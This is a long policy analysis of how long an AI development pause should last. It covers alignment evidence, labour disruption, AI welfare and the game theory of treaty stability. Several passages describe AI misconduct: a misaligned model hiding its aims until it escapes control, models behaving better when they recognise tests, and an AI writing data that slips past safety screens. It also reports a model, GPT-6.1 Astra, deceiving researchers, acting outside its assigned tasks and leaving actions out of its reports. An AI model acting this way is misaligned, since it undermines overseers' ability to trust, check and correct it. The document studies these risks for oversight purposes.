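The most useful evidence would come from successful predictions about stronger AI. Researchers could develop a safety method on a weaker model, record a prediction of how a more capable model would behave after the same treatment, and then test that prediction. They wouldn't have to break the pause, because they could work upwards through existing models. A long run of correct predictions would suggest that the methods carry over to more capable models, which Gan's schedule depends on.

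But the most important prediction is about a model above the ceiling, and nobody can test that model until the pause ends. Results from earlier models may be a poor guide to it if those models were all too weak to escape human control and it is strong enough to do so. Kokotajlo warns of hidden failures for this reason. A misaligned AI that understands its situation could conceal its aims until it no longer needs to.

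Planted faults test whether people would notice such an AI. One team trains a fault into a model, such as lying whenever a certain company comes up, and a second team tries to find it without knowing what it is or whether it exists. This gives a detection rate, which most other alignment evidence lacks. Establishing a high rate takes many trials. If testers find all 30 planted faults, they could still be missing almost 10 per cent of faults of the same kind. To bring that figure down to 1 per cent, they would need to find about 300 in a row. The testers should also examine some models without planted faults, because a team that reported a fault in every model would have a perfect detection rate.

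Accidental faults may not resemble deliberately planted ones, and a test that catches accidental faults may miss those made by an opponent who keeps trying to beat it. For example, developers might screen training data for anything that could make a model misaligned. An AI that could practise against the screen might eventually write data that passed it and still caused misalignment. Under Plan A, AI would help to build its successors, so a misaligned AI might have the chance to do this. Before relying on a test, reviewers should ask how hard anyone has tried to beat it.

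Incident rates come from real use, which includes situations that no tester thought of. Small incidents can also be early signs of larger ones. 80,000 Hours notes that the break-in at Hugging Face combined kinds of behaviour that people had already seen separately. To calculate a rate, reviewers would need to know how much people were using AI as well as how many incidents occurred. If incidents rose from ten in one million hours of work to fifteen in three million, the rate would have halved.

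The rate of reported incidents can also change for reasons unrelated to alignment. It rises when better monitoring catches more incidents, and falls if companies stop reporting them or AI gets better at hiding them. Rules can make the rate less reliable. Westover points out that if auditors block models they judge dangerous, companies have a reason not to release models or run them on tasks where they might misbehave, so the public may know less about what AI can do. A pause that ended when incidents became rare would also reward companies for not finding them.

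A safety case combines all this evidence into a written argument that a system won't cause serious harm. Outside reviewers look for flaws in the argument and can see which assumptions it needs and which ones nobody has tested. A good case for resuming development would have to explain why methods that worked on existing AI will also work on the next model, and what would happen if they didn't.

Westover's main objection, that nobody yet knows how to make a convincing safety case for a dangerously capable model, also applies during a pause. His objection to waiting for a safety case to fail has less force there. He compares this to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge, when the brakes may be weaker than the driver thinks. During a pause, development has already stopped, so assessors can take their time when the evidence is in doubt.

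The length of the pause then depends heavily on whether assessors have to prove danger or make a convincing case for safety. Westover worries that they may find no strong evidence of danger even when the danger is high. Weak tests will therefore shorten the pause if development resumes unless someone proves it dangerous, and prolong it, perhaps for too long, if development resumes only when someone makes a convincing case that it is safe. Westover counts an overlong pause as a risk too. Lifland thinks that disputed judgments are unavoidable at present. He would still give governments the power to block models, because he trusts companies even less than governments to weigh the public's interests against their own.

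Assessors also need to consider companies' security. Westover notes that thieves may steal algorithms from a company with poor security and use them dangerously, even if the company never builds a dangerous model. If this is likely, good alignment results at one company are a weak reason for everyone to resume development.

### OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI delayed its own progress because of evidence like this. It had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October, according to Gangwar's summary of a report in *The Wall Street Journal* (*OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra*, 2026). People expected the model to be much better at working without human help than GPT-6 Astra, which was only a few weeks old. But in internal tests it failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and did things outside its assigned tasks.

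Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said that GPT-6.1 Astra had done worse than its predecessor in two evaluations (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*). One tested whether the model stayed within its authorised scope, and the other whether it properly reported what it had done. OpenAI reportedly cancelled the release because the model did not meet safety standards (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, citing *The New York Times*).

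The decision shows that a company can act on alignment evidence even when a commercial launch is weeks away. OpenAI could compare the model with its predecessor, see that it was worse in ways that matter, and hold it back without estimating the chance of a catastrophe.

A comparison like this is less useful for ending a pause, because the better-behaved model may still be unsafe. If each model only has to match the last, standards never rise, and declines that seem too minor to act on could add up over several generations. The failure to report actions also makes incident rates less reliable, because investigators who rely on an AI's own account will miss whatever it leaves out.

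The decision also delayed only the release of a model that OpenAI had already built and could test. People deciding whether to end a pause would have to judge a model that didn't exist yet.

If a later model scores better on alignment tests, reviewers can't tell from the scores alone how much of the improvement is real, because an AI that recognises a test may behave better in it than it does at work. They could compare the model's behaviour in tests and in ordinary use, or make the tests harder to distinguish from real tasks. If scores improve while the model also gets better at recognising tests, reviewers should give the improvement less weight when deciding whether to end a pause.

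## Social disruption while capability stands still

A pause stops AI from becoming more capable, but people can still copy the AI they already have, make it cheaper, and find new uses for it. If that AI is at human level, each copy is roughly one more expert worker. The AI workforce can then grow as fast as factories make chips, even if nobody trains a better model.

Costs would probably fall too. According to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, the price of a given level of AI performance has fallen by about 47 per cent a quarter since 2023. At that rate, AI work that cost $100,000 a year at the start of a pause would cost about $8,000 after one year and $600 after two. Better algorithms account for part of the fall, so a pause that also covered research would slow the decline.

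Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours in July that even if AI progress had stopped that day, the next 20 years would bring a change comparable to the internet. A pause at human level would start with far more useful AI than existed then.

### Plan A's projections

Kokotajlo compares human-level AI to a new population that doubles once or twice a year. At first it can do only desk jobs, but later, with robots, it can do physical work too. While this population is small, it has little effect on total output, but once it outgrows the human workforce, the whole economy grows at nearly the same rate as the AI population.

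In the Plan A scenario, the economy is growing by about 85 per cent a year by 2032 to 2033. US growth then stays above 80 per cent until 2039, according to *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review on the forum LessWrong. Seven years at 80 per cent would make an economy about 60 times larger, and AI capability stands still for most of those years.

Governments worry that even faster growth would be destabilising, so they limit it to about one doubling a year. They do this with tradable permits for chips and robots, which allow production to grow no more than fourfold a year. In 2032 the United States caps robots at 80 million, and a permit for one robot costs about $200,000.

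Most of the permit money goes to American adults as a citizens' dividend. Benzinga's *Could AI Pay Americans $1 Million Each?* gives the amounts as $45,000 per person in 2032, $1 million by 2035 and $10 million by 2040. Adults elsewhere, except in China, get an average of $1,200 a year at first. By 2036–37, only 8 per cent of Americans have jobs.

Kokotajlo expects people to be happy with the wealth but find the period "very bewildering and scary". New political factions would replace the old ones, and some ideologies would die out. Society would change more slowly than the economy, because people would still think at their usual speed.

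The figures for 2032 are at least consistent with each other. Selling 80 million robot permits at $200,000 each would raise $16 trillion, and paying $45,000 to about 270 million adults would cost about $12 trillion. But companies will pay that much for a permit only if they expect the robot to earn it back. If AI takes over desk jobs on schedule and useful robots arrive late, people could lose their wages years before permit sales raise enough money to replace that income.

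### What the projections assume

Windfall Trust's *Brief #14*, a newsletter on the economics of AI, identifies two important assumptions in Plan A's economics supplement: that AI will soon be able to replace human workers in research and development, and that work people specifically want a human to do will add almost nothing to output. The newsletter adds that the supplement leaves out most of the frictions that slow real economies.

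Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, objects that the supplement moves too quickly from AI that can do a task to robots that are reliable, legal to use and part of how companies work. He also doubts that permit revenue could pay everyone $1 million a year. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* answers that its authors have argued for rapid adoption in detail and that Krier doesn't engage with those arguments. In the discussion below the post, one of them guesses that the real disagreement is over whether AI will ever run the whole supply chain for robots and chips. If it does, factories can multiply without waiting for workers, but even a few stages that still need people would limit the speed of everything else.

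Robot production also has a lot of room to grow. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* estimates that factories made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025 and that production was doubling every six months. If that continued, factories would have made about 350 million by the end of 2032, far more than Plan A's American cap. If production doubled every ten months instead, as it does for four-legged robots, they would have made about 10 million by then. Epoch AI warns that the faster trend starts from a tiny, anomalous base.

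Some economists doubt explosive growth because new ideas are getting harder to find. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* cites an estimate that American research productivity halves every 13 years. This objection is weaker for growth during a pause at human-level AI, because much of that growth would come from adding workers, and a research workforce that doubled every year would easily make up for the decline.

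The forecasts below are far apart, although all of them assume that AI makes great progress:

| Forecast | Economic growth per year | Employment |
|---|---|---|
| Plan A | About 85% by 2032–33 | 8% of Americans in work in 2036–37 |
| LessWrong review of Plan A | 30–60% | A large shock, most likely around 2031, without regulation |
| Epoch AI's GATE model | About 6–60% while AI is automating the economy | No figure |
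| Survey of economists and AI experts | 3.5% by 2050 | 55% of US adults in the labour force by 2050 |

The GATE figures come from Epoch AI's *Announcing GATE*, which projects growth at 2 to 20 times the recent average of 3 per cent. In the survey, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026), respondents imagined extremely rapid AI progress by 2030 but still expected only about 10 million fewer jobs by 2050, though they thought the richest tenth would own 80 per cent of all wealth. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* gives some of their reasons. Electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity, and ageing populations and trade wars may offset some of AI's benefits.

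If the economists are right, a five-year pause would cause so little disruption that reviewers could mostly ignore it when setting the length. But most people would lose their jobs before the pause ended if Plan A's projections are even half right. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, calls the projections overly optimistic but thinks the plan would still work with much slower growth. The dividend would be smaller, but people would have longer to adjust.

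### What employment data show so far

Studies published in 2026 don't settle how AI is affecting jobs. Ramp, which manages company expenses, and Revelio Labs, which collects workforce data, compared firms that use AI heavily with similar firms that were slower to adopt it. The heavy users increased their staff by 10 to 12 per cent relative to the others, and their early-career staff grew by a similar amount. As Windfall Trust points out, the heavy users may have taken customers from their rivals, in which case total employment may not have grown.

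Guy Lichtinger and Seyed Hosseini of Harvard point out that firms that are already growing tend to buy AI along with many other things, so the data can't show whether AI led them to hire. An MIT FutureTech study found that the share of S&P 500 companies using AI rose from 5 per cent in 2022 to 21 per cent in 2025, with no effect on investment or productivity. Goldman Sachs expects AI to temporarily displace over 9 per cent of American workers during a ten-year transition.

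AI's small effects today are a poor guide to its effects during a later pause, because an AI workforce that keeps doubling is easy to overlook until shortly before it matches the human one. Suppose AI does 1 per cent as much work as people do, and the amount doubles every year. It would match the human workforce in less than seven years, with half of the increase coming in the last year. Reviewers two years before that point would find AI doing only a quarter as much work as people.

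### When disruption is a reason to wait

The case for a longer pause is that people need time to secure their incomes and rights before a larger change. Kokotajlo worries that governments will have less reason to care about citizens whose work they no longer need. Workers have influence now because they can strike and because governments depend on their taxes. They could use a pause to turn that influence into legal guarantees before they lose it.

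Anthropic accepts a version of this argument. Its economic policy framework supports slowing AI development if job losses outpace the economy's ability to adjust, provided the same rule applies to every company. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, suggests that both sides of the AI debate agree on triggers in advance, such as unemployment above 25 per cent. People who expect AI to be an ordinary technology could accept this because they don't think unemployment will get that high. Mowshowitz likes the idea but doubts that anyone would honour the agreement, since people have crossed earlier red lines with little hesitation.

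A longer pause would not bring back jobs that existing AI has already taken. Once only 8 per cent of people are in work, few jobs are left to protect, and waiting for employment to recover could prolong the pause for ever. An unfinished protection is a stronger reason to wait. Another year is probably worthwhile if a legislature expects to pass a permanent dividend in that time, but it may achieve nothing if the legislature has already been deadlocked for three years.

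### When disruption is a reason to stop waiting

A government needs money, competent officials and public trust to inspect data centres and keep an international agreement. Severe unrest could leave it short of all three, and the pause might then collapse without warning. People may also resent waiting for cures and comforts that a more capable AI could provide.

Ending the pause helps only if the next AI removes the cause of the unrest. If people are protesting because AI has taken their jobs, a more capable AI will probably make things worse. The case for ending the pause is stronger when people are angry about the pause itself, or when the government is so weak that an orderly end would be safer than a collapse. Even then, the next system may be unsafe.

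Plan A would also deprive people of less than the word "pause" suggests, because the economy would keep growing and human-level AI could work on medicine. The LessWrong review argues that Plan S, the near-total halt, would be less politically stable because its economy would grow much more slowly, while Plan A's dividend would reduce the risk of a backlash. If discontent is rising because a few people receive most of the gains, sharing those gains more widely would address it more directly than building superintelligence sooner.

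### Limiting deployment instead

A third option is to limit how quickly people deploy existing AI, without changing the length of the pause. This addresses the immediate cause of the disruption, and reviewers don't have to weigh job losses against alignment research when they set an end date.

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) gives this option its best theoretical support. It models a technology that raises productivity but may turn out to be harmful, while society learns about the danger over time. In the model, the best course is to adopt the technology gradually, usually slowly at first and then faster.

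*Regulating Transformative Technologies* finds, surprisingly, that if a technology's possible damage is large and proportional to its productivity, society should adopt it more slowly the faster it improves. Faster growth increases the possible damage, but adopting a year early still gains only one year of benefits. Suppose that adopting a technology this year instead of next brings a gain worth 1, but there is a 5 per cent chance that it is harmful, which people would find out by waiting a year. If they adopt it now and it is harmful, they can't undo it, and it does damage equal to its productivity each year for ten years, starting next year. If productivity stays at 1, the expected damage is 0.5, so adopting now is better. If productivity grows by 20 per cent a year, the expected damage is about 1.6, so waiting is better.

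In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, as in Koh and Sanguanmoo's, companies left alone would move too fast. They give the example of disinformation, which could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media platforms. They find that applying the same rule to every industry helps but is generally not enough. According to Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI*, the best result could come from combining a tax on machine learning with restrictions on particular industries.

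The economist Joshua Gans (2024) argues that the best speed of adoption depends on whether regulators can discover harms without using the technology. If they learn mainly from real use, faster adoption reveals problems sooner, which is most useful when people can reverse the adoption. A city that replaced its bus drivers with AI could hire drivers again if the service got worse, but a country that stopped training doctors for ten years would find it much harder to go back.

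A pause makes this kind of learning easier. When a new model comes out every few months, a two-year study of AI in schools ends up describing an outdated product. If capability doesn't change, the results still apply when the study ends. Governments could therefore allow rapid adoption where mistakes are easy to correct, limit it elsewhere, and loosen the limits as results come in.

The model is about how fast to use a technology, so it supports a longer pause only indirectly. If governments can enforce limits on deployment, they could apply the same limits to the next AI, and slow adjustment would not be a reason to delay developing it. If companies would ignore the limits, or if a few copies of the next AI could do great harm, governments would have to rely on the pause instead.

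Plan A combines a deployment cap with its pause, but the LessWrong review would leave the robot cap out of the main agreement. Negotiating a robot cap could delay the pause. China would object to a limit per person, which would reduce its lead in robots, and the United States would object to a limit based on how many robots each country already has. The two countries would also have to agree on what counts as a robot. Within the United States, Democrats might demand strict caps to save jobs, while Republicans might want looser ones to create wealth.

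Governments that postponed the robot question would still have a safety reason to limit computing power from the start, because the stockpile of chips is growing. Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought calls this stockpile "dry tinder".

### What reviewers could measure

Unemployment is a poor guide to social disruption because it counts only people who are looking for work. If 60 of 100 adults have jobs and 3 are looking for one, the unemployment rate is about 5 per cent. If 10 of the workers then lose their jobs and give up looking, the rate rises only to about 6 per cent, although a sixth of the jobs have gone. In Plan A's late 2030s, with 8 in every 100 people working and perhaps 2 looking, unemployment would be 20 per cent, too low to set off Buterin's trigger of 25 per cent.

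Windfall Trust suggests watching hiring and labour force participation instead. Hiring falls early, because companies can stop recruiting without dismissing anyone. Other measures would show whether people still have incomes and influence:

| Indicator | Warning sign | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring and participation, by age and occupation | Young people can't find first jobs in work that AI does well | An ordinary recession also reduces hiring |
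| Labour's share of national income | It falls year after year while output rises | A dividend may be replacing the lost wages |
| Tax revenue | It falls along with wages | Permit fees may be making up the difference |
| Concentration of computing power | A few owners hold a growing share | Owners may rent their chips to many users |

The economist Pascual Restrepo finds that once AI can do all essential work, wages approach the cost of the computing power needed to do the same job, and labour's share of income approaches zero. If an AI can do an accountant's work for $600 a year, few clients will pay a human much more. A falling labour share would not be alarming by itself, but a government that taxes mostly wages would run short of money just as people needed more support.

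Reviewers should therefore compare labour's share with tax revenue. If wages fall but revenue rises and reaches households, society is adapting. If both fall, the government is losing the means to support people, which is a much stronger reason to delay a further shock. Dynan and Elmendorf (2026) analyse what several such scenarios would mean for the US federal debt. Since nobody knows which will happen, they particularly value policies that would work in all of them.

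Even total output is hard to measure. Epoch AI calculates that official statistics understate US growth by about 0.3 percentage points because they miss most of what the chipmaker Nvidia earns from its American operations. The gap could reach 2 points by 2028, more than half the growth the surveyed economists expected from rapid AI progress.

### The AI systems themselves

A long pause may affect AI systems as well as people, because human-level AI might be sentient, meaning that it can have experiences that feel good or bad. Plan A responds to this possibility by providing for AI welfare teams, payment for AI systems, and a right for them to refuse unpleasant tasks. But critics object that while Plan A covers the economics of the pause at length, its main text never discusses whether it is right to hold minds equal to the best human experts at a fixed level for years, for human convenience.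 Plan A even concedes in a footnote that the AI systems would steer the world in a different direction if they could.

Limiting AIs' capability need not harm them, since a person of ordinary intelligence is not worse off for never becoming a genius. Their working conditions and the number of copies could matter far more. In the scenario, 60 million AI agents run at 20 times human speed in the early 2030s. If they have experiences, together they could live through the equivalent of 1.2 billion years in one year.

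If the number of AI copies doubled every year, the fifth year of a pause would contain more of their experience than the first four put together. A short extension late in the pause could therefore do more harm than a long one early on if the work is unpleasant for them, or more good if they enjoy their lives. Researchers could use the early years to look for evidence either way, and governments could limit the number of copies until there was some. Ending the pause would not remove the problem, because people would then create even more capable minds without knowing how to treat the ones they already had.

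## How long the agreement can hold

A pause agreement lasts only while each country would rather keep it than break it, and that preference can change over several years. A secret project may make progress, better algorithms may let it do more with few chips, and the stock of legal chips keeps growing. A new government may also dislike the agreement its predecessor signed.

### One country pausing alone

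A country can pause without an agreement, but only for as long as its lead allows. Lifland and colleagues put the American lead over China at four to eight months. Chan told a US congressional committee that the best Chinese models were "several months or more" behind. But Lifland and colleagues think China would need about a year to catch up if the United States stopped advancing, because much of China's progress comes from American work. Chinese companies train models on the output of American ones (distillation) and use algorithms that Americans discovered.

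Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, explains why catch-up time is longer than the lead. The follower advances partly through its own research and partly by borrowing from the leader. Borrowing closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month, so it slows down as the gap narrows. If the gap is *G*, borrowing closes a share *δ* of it each month and the follower's own research adds *a* a month, then

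catch-up time = (1/*δ*) × ln(1 + *δG*/*a*)

Suppose the follower is six months, or 100 points, behind. While the leader was moving, the follower kept pace by gaining almost 17 points a month, about 13 of them borrowed. Once the leader stops, the follower covers the first 50 points in under four months but needs over eight for the rest, because it has less to borrow as the gap closes. By the end it gains only 3.4 points a month. Catching up takes 12 months, whereas a follower that had kept the same pace without borrowing would take six.

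In Gan's full model, borrowing accounts for 81 per cent of the follower's progress at the start. Nobody has measured this share, so Gan infers it from the AI Futures Project's estimates of the lead and the catch-up time. If the estimate is roughly right, better security would lengthen a unilateral pause. In the model, halving the rate of borrowing raises the catch-up time from 12 to 14.9 months.

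In Gan's scenario, the leader uses up its lead by pausing for a year of safety research, which lowers the global probability of catastrophe from 80 to 29 per cent. This assumes that the first country to reach human-level AI ends the danger from the other. If the follower's development continues anyway, the pause lowers the probability only from 99 to 94 per cent.

A rival also changes which rules work best. A monthly hazard limit slows the leader most when AI is close to human level, which gives the follower time to catch up at the most dangerous stage. In Gan's scenario, the limit reduces the danger from the leader's AI but raises the global probability of catastrophe from 80 to 97 per cent. Reserving fixed shares of computing power for customers and safety research spreads the delay more evenly and lowers that probability to 41 per cent.

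Lifland and colleagues still want the United States to start alone if it has to. China might follow, and the United States could speed up again if China came close to overtaking it. American companies also can't yet protect their models from foreign spies, so if they race ahead, China might soon get the same capabilities. Slowing down would give the companies time to improve security. But the American lead is far shorter than the many years of slowdown that Lifland considers necessary, so a pause of that length needs an agreement.

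### Why countries might cheat

When both countries pause, neither falls behind. In Gan's scenario, under the same assumption that the first country to finish ends the danger, a joint pause of 12 months lowers the probability of catastrophe to 27 per cent, and one of 36 months lowers it to 2.3 per cent.

Each country might do better still by advancing in secret while the other waited. Gan models this as a game between two governments, with illustrative payoffs. Each government values survival at 1 and strategic control at another 4, and expects half of that control in an open race. The chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent if both pause, 20 per cent if one advances and 40 per cent if both do. Developing more capable AI lowers a government's payoff by 0.8, and pausing lowers it by 0.2.

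| Outcome | Value to the country |
|---|---|
| It advances secretly and the other doesn't respond | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 2.5 |
| Both race | 1.0 |
| It pauses while the other advances | 0.6 |

Pausing together, for example, is worth 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5. Both countries prefer this to a race, which is worth 1.0. But each country gains by advancing whatever the other does, so without monitoring they both race.

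Monitoring helps if it reveals a secret advance early enough for the other country to restart its own development. The two countries then race, which is worth 1.0 to each. The threat to restart is believable because continuing to wait is worth only 0.6.

A government that cheats gets a payoff of 3.2 if it succeeds and 1.0 if inspectors catch it in time, compared with 2.5 for keeping the agreement. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of being caught in time reaches 32 per cent.

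The time available is the response window. For the leader, this is the time the follower needs to catch up minus the time the leader needs to restart. With a 12-month window, inspectors can deter a secret programme even if they would take 31 months on average to find one. This level of monitoring takes away 0.86 of the 1.5 that each country gains by pausing instead of racing.

Deterrence of this kind depends on governments weighing the odds as they do in the model. A government that cheated anyway would succeed 68 per cent of the time. Cutting that to 10 per cent would take six times as much monitoring, which would cost more than three times what each country gains from the agreement.

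### The shrinking response window

During the pause, both countries keep adding chips. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months. The gap between the two countries' AI stays the same, but a secret programme that starts later has more computing power and catches up sooner. Inspectors then have less time to find it, so they need to monitor more intensively, and the cost rises:

| Months into the pause | Catch-up time in months | Cost of monitoring | Value of pausing after that cost |
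|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 1.01 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 1.80 | 0.70 |

Both countries would rather race once the value in the last column falls below 1.0, which happens when the response window is shorter than 6.89 months. Gan calls this length the critical window. In the example, catch-up time falls to 6.89 months after 18.9 months. Inspectors could still deter cheating after that, but neither country would agree to pay for the inspections.

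Small changes to the example move this date a long way:

| Change | Last month in which both countries would cooperate |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same amount of safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| Restarting takes two months instead of none | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
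| The follower borrows nothing from the leader | Never |

Safety research extends the agreement because it makes cooperation more valuable. In the original example, the follower learns about safety half as fast as the leader. If the agreement requires the follower to match the leader and inspectors verify this, a 36-month pause carries about a third less risk. Gan applies this reduction to the 10 per cent chance of catastrophe when both countries pause. This raises the value of pausing from 2.5 to 2.6, so countries are less tempted to cheat and willing to pay more for monitoring. A response window of 5.44 months is then enough.

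Gan's pause is due to end after 36 months. The 31.8 months for cheaper monitoring is the point from which a secret programme could no longer catch up before the leader restarted anyway, not the point at which cooperation fails. In a longer pause, cooperation would fail at about month 37, according to Gan's equations.

### Comparison with Plan A's five years

Plan A's pause at human level lasts 60 months, much longer than any of these periods. Under Gan's equations, the catch-up time falls to only about one month by month 60. Deterring a secret advance would then take 11 times as much monitoring as at the start. Both countries would agree to that much only if monitoring had become about six times cheaper.

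Gan describes the dates as boundaries for one set of assumptions, not estimates of how long a treaty would last. The dates depend heavily on the payoffs. In one variation, Gan replaces the invented chances of catastrophe with those from the scenario itself, which are 2.3 per cent for a 36-month joint pause and 80 per cent for a race. At first, a race is so dangerous that a government would keep waiting even after catching its rival cheating, so it can't deter the rival by threatening to restart development. Safety research makes the threat believable after 6.1 months, but cooperation then lasts only until month 10.4. If development at full speed carries only a 25 per cent risk, the countries gain so little from pausing that the agreement fails almost immediately.

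The example also treats being overtaken as a decisive loss. But a follower that cheated from the first day of the 36-month pause would still reach human-level AI after the leader, because it could borrow nothing from the leader once it was ahead. If only the race to human level matters, a temporary lead would gain the follower little, and the agreement could last longer. The lead matters more if a country can use it to attack its rival's data centres or steal its research.

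Plan A would also make the two countries more alike, since they would raise a shared capability ceiling and publish their research. If the countries are equal, one that advances secretly takes the lead immediately, so how long cooperation lasts depends on how large a lead would be decisive. If a decisive lead equals the progress a full-speed programme makes in its first 12 months, cooperation lasts until month 12.4. If the first six months' progress is enough, cooperation never starts.

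In Gan's model, the window shrinks because the cheater's computing power keeps growing. Plan A's inspections would limit that growth. Inspectors at chip factories would make sure that every new chip went to a monitored data centre, so a secret project would have only the chips it had hidden at the start and any it managed to smuggle later. Its catch-up time would then shrink mainly because of better algorithms.

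The cost of monitoring is uncertain too. In Gan's example, monitoring uses up more than half the gain from cooperation from the start, but Gan chose that cost for illustration, and real inspections could cost more or less. Gan's model also leaves out the risk that inspectors learn military or commercial secrets.

### Hidden chips, public algorithms and stockpiles

Better algorithms could shorten the decade or more that a secret project with 1.5 per cent of the world's chips would need to build dangerous AI. If the computing power needed to train a given model halved every year, then after about six years the project could train a model that would have required all the world's chips at the start.

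Plan A's openness makes this problem worse, because a secret project can use the published research too. Plan A would therefore raise capability mainly by adding computing power, which a secret project can't copy. Even so, Astral Codex Ten predicts that agreements based on inspection will become impossible once a university's computers can train a dangerous AI, since anyone could hide that much hardware.

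Adding computing power creates a different danger, the stockpile that Davidson calls dry tinder. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* considers what would happen if the added computers made a later burst of AI progress ten times faster. The agreement would also leave behind published algorithms that governments had banned as too dangerous to use, and a country that quit could start using them almost at once. The paper also points out that more and more companies and countries would have enough computing power and software to join the race.

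Plan A proposes mutually assured compute destruction as a way to make the agreement last. In the scenario, China builds its new data centres in Canada, within American reach, and the United States builds its new ones in Mongolia, within Chinese reach. If the deal ended, American and Canadian forces would try to seize the Chinese data centres, and China would destroy its own chips before they could be captured.

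Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, doubts that this would keep the peace. Nuclear deterrence works partly because each side can still strike back after an attack. Data centres within easy reach of a rival could instead tempt it to seize them first, and a false alarm might lead to the destruction of the whole stock. According to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, Larsen, the scenario's first-named author, thinks building so many data centres makes sense only if inspections are reliable, the chips really would be destroyed, and adding computing power quickly has large benefits.

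### Governments that change their minds

An agreement can also fail when nobody has cheated. Friedman points out that inspectors can check whether a country has kept its promises, but they can't give its next government a reason to go on keeping them. Astral Codex Ten cites two precedents, both of which had inspections. The START treaties and their successor, New START, limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for decades, until tensions over Ukraine led to New START's suspension in 2023 and it expired in 2026. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years before the United States left it after a change of president.

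Friedman thinks the terms of Plan A would make it especially vulnerable. China would get time to catch up and access to American research, which might make the deal unacceptable in Washington. If the United States kept its lead, Beijing might see the agreement as a way to hold China back.

In Gan's model, cooperation ends after 18.9 months if both countries expect the leader to win half of strategic control in a race, but after 10.8 months if they expect it to win 55 per cent. The follower can then expect only 45 per cent of control under the agreement too, so it gains less by pausing and more by cheating. If both countries expect the leader to win only 45 per cent, cooperation lasts 25.7 months. An agreement that a weaker country finds humiliating may therefore end early even if inspections work perfectly.

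Plan A also leaves open how its members would settle disagreements. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan specifies what each side can see but not how the sides would decide how to respond. Two governments could look at the same evidence, disagree about whether a training run was dangerous, and each accuse the other of breaking the agreement.

### The chance of collapse

Lifland estimates a roughly 35 to 40 per cent chance that the agreement dissolves or becomes seriously impaired within five years, with each kind of failure contributing about half. He stresses that this estimate is very uncertain. It corresponds to a constant hazard of 0.7 to 0.85 per cent a month, or about 9 to 10 per cent a year.

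If the risk of collapse stayed constant over time, the agreement would have a 60 to 65 per cent chance of lasting five years and a 36 to 42 per cent chance of lasting ten. Plan A requires it to last about ten years, because the plan's pause at human level begins roughly five years after the deal. On these figures, the agreement would probably fail before the pause was over.

According to Friedman, the AI Futures Project's own analysis gives a 48 per cent chance that an agreement would collapse or be seriously impaired within ten years. This is lower than the 58 to 64 per cent that Lifland's five-year estimate would imply if the yearly risk of failure stayed constant. The two estimates are compatible if the risk falls over time, so that an agreement that had survived its first five years would have only a 13 to 20 per cent chance of failing in the next five.

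The hazard could plausibly fall if inspectors gain experience, governments come to trust the system, and AI makes promises easier to check. In Gan's model, however, the agreement becomes harder to sustain over time because chips accumulate.

A pause would provide some evidence of how long the agreement can hold. If inspectors are finding planted violations faster and catch-up time is steady, the agreement is probably getting stronger. If catch-up time is falling faster than detection improves, the agreement is getting weaker, even if nobody has broken the rules yet. Compliance alone is weak evidence that an agreement will last, since nobody broke the nuclear test moratorium until the month it collapsed.

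### Plan A or Plan S

Lifland prefers Plan A to Plan S, the near-total halt, mainly because he fears the agreement could collapse. If it fails after three years of Plan A, people will have used increasingly capable AI to do alignment research and improve government decisions. If it fails after three years of Plan S, they will have gained time but done much less useful work. At Lifland's rate, the chance of failure within three years is about one in four.

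He also guesses that Plan S would be more likely to collapse, because it would have less capable AI to help develop technologies that could stabilise the deal. He is not confident about this, since rapid AI progress could also upset relations between countries.

If everyone else has stopped at today's level, a secret project also needs less progress to get ahead than it would under Plan A. Supporters of a deeper halt reply that governments could destroy much of the world's stock of chips and the machines that make them. A country that secretly built a more capable AI would then still have to build robots and factories before the AI could give it much power, and others might notice.

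Supporters of Plan S also value its simplicity. Under it, nobody trains a more capable AI until there is a very strong consensus that doing so is a good idea. Plan A requires regulators to keep making fine judgments about which advances are safe, and a single misjudgment could cause the catastrophe that the agreement was meant to prevent.

Critics of Plan A add that raising capability could weaken the agreement. They argue that "no further" is a natural stopping line because everyone can see it and nobody has to negotiate its position. Once countries had crossed it together, they would have to negotiate each higher ceiling, and they would be closer to the most dangerous AI if the deal failed. Plan S would also break the companies' habit of training the next model. Its supporters cite human cloning as evidence that societies can stop developing a technology.

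Lifland concedes that the first phase of Plan S is simpler and harder to get wrong, and that Plan A carries a greater risk of catastrophe from advancing too fast. If the risk of collapse were very low, he would consider the two plans close in merit and might prefer Plan S. Even then, he would want to build superintelligence within about 30 to 100 years because of the risks of pandemics, nuclear war and secret projects.

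*AI 2040*, as quoted in *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, gives similar advice. It recommends Plan S if the deal is stable and more capable AI would add little to safety or too much danger, and Plan A if the deal is unstable and more capable AI is both helpful and safe. The advice is less clear when the deal is unstable and more capable AI is also dangerous. A high chance of collapse makes early research more urgent, but it also makes the agreement more likely to fail just when AI is near human level and data centres are full of chips.

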